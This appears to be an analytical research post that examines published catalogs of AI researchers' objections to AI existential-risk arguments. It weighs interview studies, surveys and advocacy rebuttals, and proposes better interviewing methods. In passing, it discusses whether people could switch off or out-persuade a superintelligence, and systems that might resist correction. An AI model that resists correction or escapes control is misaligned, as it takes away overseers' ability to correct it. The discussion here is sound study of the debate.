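Other replies are much weaker. One reply to the objection that many separate things must go wrong before AI could end humanity is that AI is already harmful, which changes the subject from extinction to harm. Another is the suggestion that even a tiny probability of superintelligence, multiplied by infinity, counts against the skeptics. Trötzmüller's interviewees had complained about this kind of reasoning when they called the scenarios a case of Pascal's mugging.

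Printed sources also contain hostility that people might not express to an interviewer. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, lists insults that critics had aimed at AI safety experts, including "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". The paper gives a single reference for the whole list, so it doesn't show how common such hostility was.

Summaries of catalogs can also leave out objections. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, reduces the 2023 review to six headings, such as "AI cannot have goals or autonomy". None of them covers the objection that other problems should come first, which has its own section in the review. This is a serious omission for a group that wants to pause AI development, because people can accept all six rebuttals and still decide to campaign about something else.

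Skeptics' most developed case that intelligence is not power appears in AI Impacts' 2024 list of ten risk arguments. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. People may dominate other species because they share and store knowledge through culture and tools, not because of individual intelligence, and powerful countries do not usually exterminate weaker ones. The list also includes the objection that the main argument seems to apply to corporations, which have their own goals and more ability than any individual, so anyone making that argument has to explain why corporations haven't ended humanity. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made the same point in a 2022 essay of counterarguments. She also questioned whether very capable systems would pursue goals single-mindedly, and whether small differences between their values and ours would be disastrous.

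One reader found the list's counterarguments consistently bad, "like you haven't really been talking to good critics". The reader suggested a better counterargument, which is that today's models learn from human writing and already understand human motives well. Turner had told McLean something similar. This argument is a strong reply to the claim that machines won't understand what we want, but not to the worry that they will understand it and act otherwise.

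Philosophers have also begun to examine what critics say in the press. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) chose the three arguments they considered most popular, without doing a count, and set out each as premises and a conclusion.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Its supporters include the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who regards such talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of such a distraction. California's governor, for example, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk.

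The second argument is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, so we can work on those failings without studying superintelligence. The paper answers that this is either false or trivial. Researchers working separately could create a danger together without any of them behaving badly. If we call that a human failing too, then every technological disaster results from human failings, and preventing the relevant ones may require studying superintelligence.

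According to the third argument, people could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of its power supply, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the last three options would work, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms people at almost everything, including persuasion and making money. But a skeptic who thinks intelligence is not power disputes that inference. Defining a machine as better than us at planning doesn't establish that its plans would succeed against people who control the electricity.

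### What recurs, and how much that proves

The table compares Gates's and Trötzmüller's catalogs with the seven other collections that record a range of objections. "Partly" means people raised a weaker version of the objection or mentioned it only in passing. The table leaves out the UCL and Delphi surveys because their questions could draw out only the fourth objection.

| Objection | Gates | Trötzmüller | AI Impacts interviews | McLean | Field and colleagues | Field survey | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | AI Impacts list | Swoboda and colleagues |
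|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is far off, or progress will be slow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Design or oversight will handle it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence is not power | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Present harms, misuse or other causes matter more | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
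| There is no evidence | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The people warning us are not trustworthy | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Only the first two objections appear in every column, partly because their labels are so broad. The second row, for example, includes three different views. Shah expected developers to learn from small failures, a third of Field's respondents trusted the off switch, and the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed simply not building a doomsday computer. Someone could hold any one of these views and reject the others.

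Most of the gaps between collections come from differences in the questions asked. Field's nine statements include nothing about misuse or lack of evidence, but some respondents raised these in free-text answers. One named corporations using AI unethically as the most pressing risk, and another dismissed the assigned reading because it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Distrust of the people warning about AI is missing from Gates's interviews, where the questions were about machines. It appears where researchers were asked about the movement or where the source was critics' public writing. Hanson's complaint to AI Impacts, that people warning about AI had stopped engaging with their critics once they had funding, came up in a conversation about the state of the debate. Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that AI will struggle to have good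 research ideas. That claim is prominent only in their study because no one else asked about automating research.

The columns also share some people and sources. Field's survey repeats objections from Gates's interviews, under categories from Yampolskiy's 2021 paper. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeatedly cite the AI Impacts interview with Shah, and quote Michael Littman, whom Gates later interviewed. Gleave spoke to both AI Impacts and McLean. McLean also interviewed David Krueger, who then helped to conduct the 2025 interviews. Pinker's advice not to build the machine appears in both the 2023 review and the philosophers' paper. Treating each appearance as new evidence would count some people two or three times.

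Field's survey gives a rough figure for how many researchers agree with the off-switch objection when somebody puts it to them, which Gates's interviews couldn't provide. This figure is useful for deciding which objections to answer first. The survey doesn't independently confirm that researchers hold this objection, because Field gave them the idea.

The strongest example of independent agreement is the expectation that people will correct problems with AI as they arise. Shah, Christiano and Gleave held this view in 2019 after years of thinking about AI safety. Gates's interviewees came up with it in 2022, when fewer than half of them had heard of AI alignment, so most can't have picked it up from the optimists. But the two groups share a profession. People who build software spend much of their time finding and fixing faults, usually successfully. Their agreement is good evidence about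 the systems they have worked on, but weaker evidence about a system that might resist correction.

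## Whether the catalogs record the reasons skeptics hold

An objection can appear in every catalog without being the reason anyone is skeptical. It may be a person's first reaction to an argument they have just heard, a considered reason they have held for some time and defended against replies, or a crux, which is a belief that would change their conclusion if it changed. Objections of any kind are useful to a reader who only wants to know what people can say against the risk arguments, but an advocate who wants to change minds needs the cruxes.

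First reactions probably make up much of Gates's catalog, because only 41% of the 97 researchers in *Interviews* had already heard of AI alignment. But a little over half of the newcomers (30 people) called the alignment argument valid when they first heard it, compared with about two-thirds of those who already knew of alignment. A catalog of reasons for agreeing would therefore also contain many first reactions.

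Gates and Shermohammed thought that many objections to the alignment argument came from an intuition that the worst outcome was not very bad or not very likely. They also noticed that many researchers assumed somebody else, such as the leading companies or the government, was handling the problem. If Gates and Shermohammed were right, "testing will catch it" may be only one of several ways to express the same confidence. Someone who lost that argument could switch to another and stay just as confident.

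A sincere, considered reason need not be a crux either, since removing it may barely change the skeptic's view. One of the skeptics in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* listed five things they would have to believe before taking the threat seriously. There must be a point after which people can no longer prevent their own destruction, nobody can detect it until it has passed, it hasn't passed yet, action today can make reaching it less likely, and people can work out which actions to take and then take them. The skeptic did not believe all of them. If someone gave each condition an independent 50% chance, the chance that all five hold would be about 3%, and proving one of them would raise it only to about 6%.

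Another answer in the post came closer to stating a crux. In the section on long timelines, skeptics argued for spending less on AI safety because AGI was far off. When Trötzmüller asked what would follow if AGI were coming in 20 years, the answer was "I would definitely say let's invest a lot of effort", even if the effort was unlikely to succeed.

Interviewers can't always get such a clear answer. In 2017, jefftk tried to find the crux of Michael Littman's view that nobody could do productive work on AGI's dangers yet because AGI was many breakthroughs away. Littman had found deep learning more brittle than expected, because results he tried to replicate often depended on having many settings in just the right range. jefftk asked him to suppose that AGI would take only a lot more engineering on existing methods. Littman had trouble imagining this because it was so far from what he believed.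 He thought he probably still wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure. If he guessed right, the missing breakthroughs were a reason he had thought through, but not the one his view depended on.

On Amii's podcast in 2025, Littman gave a different reassurance, that people, not programs, are in charge. He may well have held both views all along, and a podcast for the public calls for simpler points. But someone cataloging his objections would have recorded that AGI is far off in 2017 and that humans are in control in 2025.

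### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they hold their opinions. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused a judgment often give a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

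People can also justify the opposite of an opinion they have just written down. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued fluently against their original position.

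Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far, because their experiments hid the real influences from people, who could hardly be expected to name them. They thought psychologists should ask when people can report their thinking accurately, instead of whether they ever can. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon partly answered this in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to fairly well, while people who explain themselves afterward have to reconstruct more, especially when asked why they did something.

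First reactions have the advantage that they can show how people reach their opinions. Gates's interviewees often worked through an argument during the interview, so the transcripts record something like thinking aloud, although the interviewer was arguing back. Trötzmüller mostly heard people explain opinions they had already formed. Their reasons were probably more considered, but he couldn't observe how they had reached them.

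The interviews also differ from the stocking experiment, in which the pairs were identical and no shopper could have given a good reason for preferring one. A researcher who says that engineers usually find faults by testing has experience of them doing so, and the objection may be correct even if the researcher's doubt came from a dislike of science fiction. Interviews can therefore show that informed people find an objection plausible, and anyone can then examine it on its merits. They are much weaker evidence that the objection caused the doubt, or that a good reply would end it.

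A few interviewees raised the difficulty themselves. One of Trötzmüller's skeptics wanted more evidence about AI, but also mentioned "a big emotional thing" suggesting that people might do the right thing. When Gates asked David Duvenaud what motivated his work, Duvenaud answered, "I don't think our motivations are very clear to us", and guessed that status came first. He thought many academics had flimsy stories about why they worked in their niche, and admitted that he might have one too.

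Duvenaud also said that people "should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments", to explain why societies rarely spend money on questions like AI safety, which nobody can yet settle by experiment. A skeptic could reasonably apply the same rule and decline to believe in extinction from AI without being able to say where the argument fails, because long arguments about the future have so often been wrong. But an interviewer who asks what is wrong with the alignment argument is asking for a specific fault, and a polite interviewee will probably try to find one.

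### Declining the work

Researchers' willingness to do alignment research gives a rough check on their stated objections. If the objections in the catalog were what kept them away from this work, those who accepted the alignment argument should have been more willing to do it. Gates's figures below are broken down by whether people ever called that argument valid.

| Would you work on alignment? | Accepted the argument | Never accepted it |
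|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 25 | 9 |
| Potentially interested | 9 | 4 |
| Already working on it | 3 | 0 |
| No usable answer | 18 | 27 |

Among the 50 people with answers to both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument and 69% of those who rejected it were not interested in the work meant to address the argument. Four of the 13 people who were potentially interested had never accepted the argument.

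The match is less reliable than it looks, because Gates seldom asked the question of people who found the arguments invalid. Only 13 of them answered, so a 95% confidence interval for their 69% runs from about 39% to 91%. If everyone without a usable answer would have said no, 22% of the people who accepted the argument were interested or already involved, compared with 10% of those who never accepted it. Accepting it may therefore have made some difference.

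The result for the group of 25 is firmer. They agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do what their designers intended and that this was dangerous, but they didn't want to work on the problem. Disbelief in that argument therefore doesn't explain their reluctance.

Some people declined because they had other priorities or skills. A specialist in medical imaging could give this reason and still think the danger serious. Others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. That is partly an objection, since it implies doubt about a danger nobody has observed, and partly a practical requirement, because researchers need something to study. Incidents and experiments since 2022 have provided many examples, so anyone who meant this requirement literally should be more willing now.

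A researcher's work can differ greatly from their beliefs. Duvenaud worried about AI, but an outsider who saw only his publications might have taken him for a skeptic. He described his main research area as "a really fun niche" that suited him partly because it didn't need enormous engineering efforts. He said he was a little ashamed of having abandoned some safety papers halfway, because other people later published much the same ideas and the field found them useful.

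Gates concluded that advocates should offer researchers concrete projects close to their existing work instead of general philosophical ideas. This is sensible recruitment advice, but it also implies that some researchers whom outreach fails to recruit have no objection to AI risk arguments.

### What the follow-up says about stated views

Gates emailed the 86 researchers in the main study to ask for permission to publish their transcripts, and also asked about the interview's effects. Of the 82 who answered, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% reported taking a new action at work.

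These answers suggest that many of the views in the transcripts were not fixed. People who rejected the alignment argument in March were, if anything, more likely than those who accepted it to say in summer that the conversation had a lasting effect. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the argument, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 (60%) of the other 35, nearly all of whom had rejected it. People who put AGI more than 200 years away were less likely to report one, which may mean their views were more settled.

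But Gates didn't ask what had changed. A lasting effect could mean that a skeptic had come to accept the argument, had found a better objection, or had merely learned that alignment research exists. The follow-up didn't repeat the original questions, so it can't show how many people would have given the same answers twice. The email also came from the interviewer, which may have made people more likely to say yes out of politeness.

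People were not very consistent even about whether they had changed their own minds. Nineteen of those who replied had said during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds about anything, but seven of them later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Both answers can be true, because a person can leave a conversation unconvinced and keep thinking about it. The difference is another reason for caution about an answer given in the last minute of a call.

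More oddly, all 12 people who reported a new action had either said they weren't interested in alignment research or had no recorded answer. But only 11 of the 13 potentially interested people replied to the email. If each had the same 15% chance of reporting an action as everyone else, there would be about a 17% chance that none of them would report one. The result is therefore weak evidence that interested people acted less than others, though it gives some reason to doubt that they acted much more.

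Accepting the arguments didn't consistently predict action either. Nineteen percent of the people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a new action, compared with 9% of the others. For the instrumental incentives argument, it was 11% of those who had accepted it and 19% of the others. These comparisons rest on only 12 actions, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for characteristics that predicted how a conversation would go, then gave up on publishing the full analysis. Neither a person's AGI timeline nor their acceptance of the risk arguments predicted whether the interview would have a meaningful effect months later. People who already knew about safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. The three people already working on alignment were all academics who accepted both arguments and expected AGI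 within 50 years. Research field and h-index seemed to matter too, but the field results were unreliable.

If the recorded objections were cruxes, they should have better predicted which researchers would change their minds. The poor results are only weak evidence that the objections weren't cruxes, because Gates based the predictions on broad answers such as "valid" and "invalid", not on the individual objections.

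### The messenger and the message

Gates believed that an interviewer's behavior affects the result. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, which also tries to change beliefs and behavior, and thought that the relationship between the two people affects openness to discussion, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are. Gates also suspected that interviewers need to belong to the interviewee's world to some degree, as a student, colleague or fellow academic. If so, a different interviewer using the same script might have collected a different list of objections.

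Written material gives a partial test, since readers can't respond to the author's friendliness. In the 2022 pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 machine learning researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from authors at three large conferences in 2021. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

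Four of the eight authors were machine learning researchers whom the readers might have regarded as colleagues: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Paul Christiano. Stuart Russell is also a prominent computer scientist. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith worked for a funder of AI safety research, and the last text was Gates's own Stanford talk. All the readers went through the texts in the same order.

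| Overall place | Author | Subject | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt | How AI changes in kind as it grows | 2nd |
| 2–3 | Gates | What the 97 interviewees thought | 6th |
| 2–3 | Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1st, with Russell |
| 4–5 | Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7th |
| 4–5 | Russell | A short case for taking the risk seriously | 1st, with Bowman |
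| 6 | Christiano | Approaches to alignment research | 5th |
| 7 | Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4th |
| 8 | Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI | 3rd |

In their comments, the researchers often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and preferred realism and empirical evidence to speculation. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical texts written by and for people in machine learning. They noted that effective altruists tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, the three that came last.

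The small differences in the ranking mean little. For example, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them and Gates's talk averaged 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if readers liked the two equally. But the calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, and a test that compared each reader's two ratings might have been more sensitive.

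Commenters also doubted that the study had measured persuasion. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with them completely and change nothing. Several wanted Gates and Burns to ask researchers how much each text had changed their minds. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, and that the original write-up should have made this clearer.

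Another commenter suspected that the complaints were really about status, and that readers call an idea insightful when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, since Gates and Burns hadn't hidden them. Gates thought status was important but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers for such a test.

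Two placements in the ranking fit the status explanation poorly. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, tied for second, while Christiano, who had helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, came sixth. Gates's talk may have done well because it reported what people like the readers thought and answered their objections. The readers also had a reason to flatter Gates, who they knew was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet. But Gates saw little sign of flattery, since they criticized other texts freely and their notes on the talk were about its content.

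The order of the texts is also a problem, because the three lowest-ranked ones were consecutive, in the middle, beginning with Carlsmith's detailed case for existential risk. Readers may have disliked its argument, its style, or having to start a long philosophical talk right after Steinhardt's short posts. Separating these explanations would require giving different readers the texts in different orders.

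The study makes it harder to take an objection such as "this is speculative" at face value. The objection is sometimes a judgment that reasoning without experiments has a poor record, which would apply to the same argument from anyone. It may also sometimes be a reaction to an unfamiliar author, which a different author could avoid. A catalog would probably list both under the same heading, although only the first gives a reason to doubt the risk.

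### Catalogs made by advocates

The most direct criticism of these projects is that their makers treated objections as mistakes to correct. One commenter on Gates and Burns's study thought it rested on "a risky presupposition" that the arguments in the readings were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter thought effective altruists, given how much money they spend on AI safety, should first find out why knowledgeable researchers had different priorities. The commenter also found it suspicious that those researchers received so little intellectual credit.

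In reply, Gates recommended the part of the Stanford talk that covers interviewees' cruxes. That was a fair answer, since Gates had spent weeks asking researchers what they thought. But Gates also wrote that the disagreement wasn't surprising, because the two groups had different goals, and that someone with a selfish worldview might rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. This explains the researchers' choices without supposing they could be right about the risk.

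Trötzmüller's introduction shows some of the same attitude. He wrote that some skeptics had well-reasoned arguments, while others repeated points that had been "convincingly refuted somewhere" and had stopped thinking before they found the refutation. He regarded every argument as useful data, but suggested "looking behind the argument" for hints about how to communicate AI safety better. A reader who follows that advice will learn how to explain the case for worry but may never ask whether it is wrong.

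His editing also removed some reasons altogether. He left out general arguments about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority, unless they related to AI safety. This kept the post on topic, but many effective altruists rank extinction risks highly because extinction would prevent future generations from existing. If a skeptic thought AI safety was overrated mainly because they rejected that reasoning, the post would include only their other objections.

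Sorting the quotations by topic also hid how each person combined their arguments. Trötzmüller accepted responsibility for any argument that made less sense in his list than it had in the original conversation.

The aim of persuading can also influence which messages people look for. A commenter on the study of texts proposed introducing alignment as uncontroversially as possible, so that researchers would start thinking about it and perhaps arrive at the idea of the larger risk themselves. Another commenter was alarmed because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that skeptics would be welcome to use it too, and that the most truthful arguments would win if everyone did. That seems optimistic, because one side has most of the outreach organizations.

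The interviewer's influence is easiest to see in a transcript. While Duvenaud was describing futures that would horrify people today, Gates repeated the phrase "Being horrified by the future". A moment later Duvenaud said that Gates's reaction "makes me feel like I'm some sort of outlier". Gates didn't tell him until the end that he wasn't, and that Gates belonged to the AI safety community. Duvenaud already agreed that AI was dangerous, yet small signals led him to begin doubting how common his views were. A doctoral student who disagreed might have noticed the same signals and softened an objection without saying so.

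Readers know about this exchange because Gates published it, and that openness is a large part of the case for the catalogs. Anyone can read the 83 public transcripts to see what Gates said just before an objection and decide whether the heading fits. The project also disclosed its weaknesses, including the haphazard tagging and the questions Gates avoided asking skeptics. It reported unfavorable results from its outreach too, including that none of its interested interviewees had done anything. An organization that wanted only to look persuasive would probably have left that out.

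Trötzmüller guarded against distortion by quoting people and asking them to approve the summaries he suggested. He doesn't mention asking them to approve the headings or the arrangement, and the post doesn't include the full conversations. Still, several quotations are unflattering to his own side, including one that compares the AI safety community to a cult.

On balance, the charge of bias is stronger against the headings, the replies and the conclusions about outreach than against the objections themselves. An advocate has good reason to record an opponent's words correctly, but is tempted to stop at a list of objections to answer, before finding out which of them matter to the people who raised them.

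### Better checks

The easiest improvement would be to send each skeptic a short summary of their whole position and ask what is wrong or missing. Researchers would learn more this way than by asking the skeptic to approve a sentence, because the skeptic could say that the third objection on the list was an afterthought, or that the main reason was missing. The researchers could then publish the corrections next to the summaries.

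Researchers could also test how well advocates understand the skeptics they are cataloging. A commenter on the study of texts suggested asking safety communicators to predict which materials would work best before running the test. The same method would work for objections, with advocates predicting which replies a group of skeptics will find convincing. Accurate predictions would probably mean the advocates understand the objections, while confident but wrong ones would mean the catalog has missed something.

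To help separate main reasons from minor ones, an interviewer could ask each person to divide 100 points among the objections they raised. Someone might give 80 points to the objection that AGI is far off and five to each of four others. Without the points, a catalog would list all five as equal reasons.

The interviewer should next ask how the researcher's estimate would change if their main objection failed. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 1% and says that testing will catch dangerous faults. The interviewer asks for a new estimate, assuming that testing can't catch them. If the answer is 20%, the original estimate depends heavily on the belief that testing works. If it is 1.5%, the researcher is relying on something else, and the interviewer should ask what.

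Trötzmüller proposed a more thorough version with a technique called Double Crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds. The interviewer has to name such a belief too, which might ease the suspicion that only one side is open to correction. But the technique takes a lot of time, and Littman's trouble with a single hypothetical suggests that some people can't say what they would think in a world very different from the one they expect.

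Researchers could test whether objections depend on who is asking by randomly assigning interviewees to an advocate or a skeptic with the same script. If twice as many people accepted the alignment argument when an advocate presented it, the published figures would partly reflect the interviewer. Skeptical interviewers would bring their own bias, but they would probably follow up different answers. The commenter who suggested the prediction test also proposed paying a standing panel of machine learning researchers, who could look for flaws in safety arguments. This would let skeptics help judge the replies as well as supply the objections.

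Interviewing the same people again a few weeks later, with no new arguments in between, would show how stable their views are. Even if 58 of 100 people accept an argument in both March and April, 12 could have switched in each direction, and almost a quarter of the individual answers would then be unreliable.

A longer gap allows a better test, because events that the first interviews could only pose as hypotheticals may since have happened. In November 2023, a reader of Trötzmüller's post asked how many of the 22 had changed their minds. The question is more interesting now. Many of Gates's interviewees doubted AGI because they couldn't see how the methods of 2022 would lead to it, and one of Trötzmüller's said that a date 20 years off would justify a lot of effort. Someone could interview both groups again, with a skeptic conducting half the interviews. An old objection was probably a crux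 for those who have dropped it and started to worry, but not for those who have dropped it and found another reason not to worry. The interviewer could ask the people who found another reason what has stayed the same.
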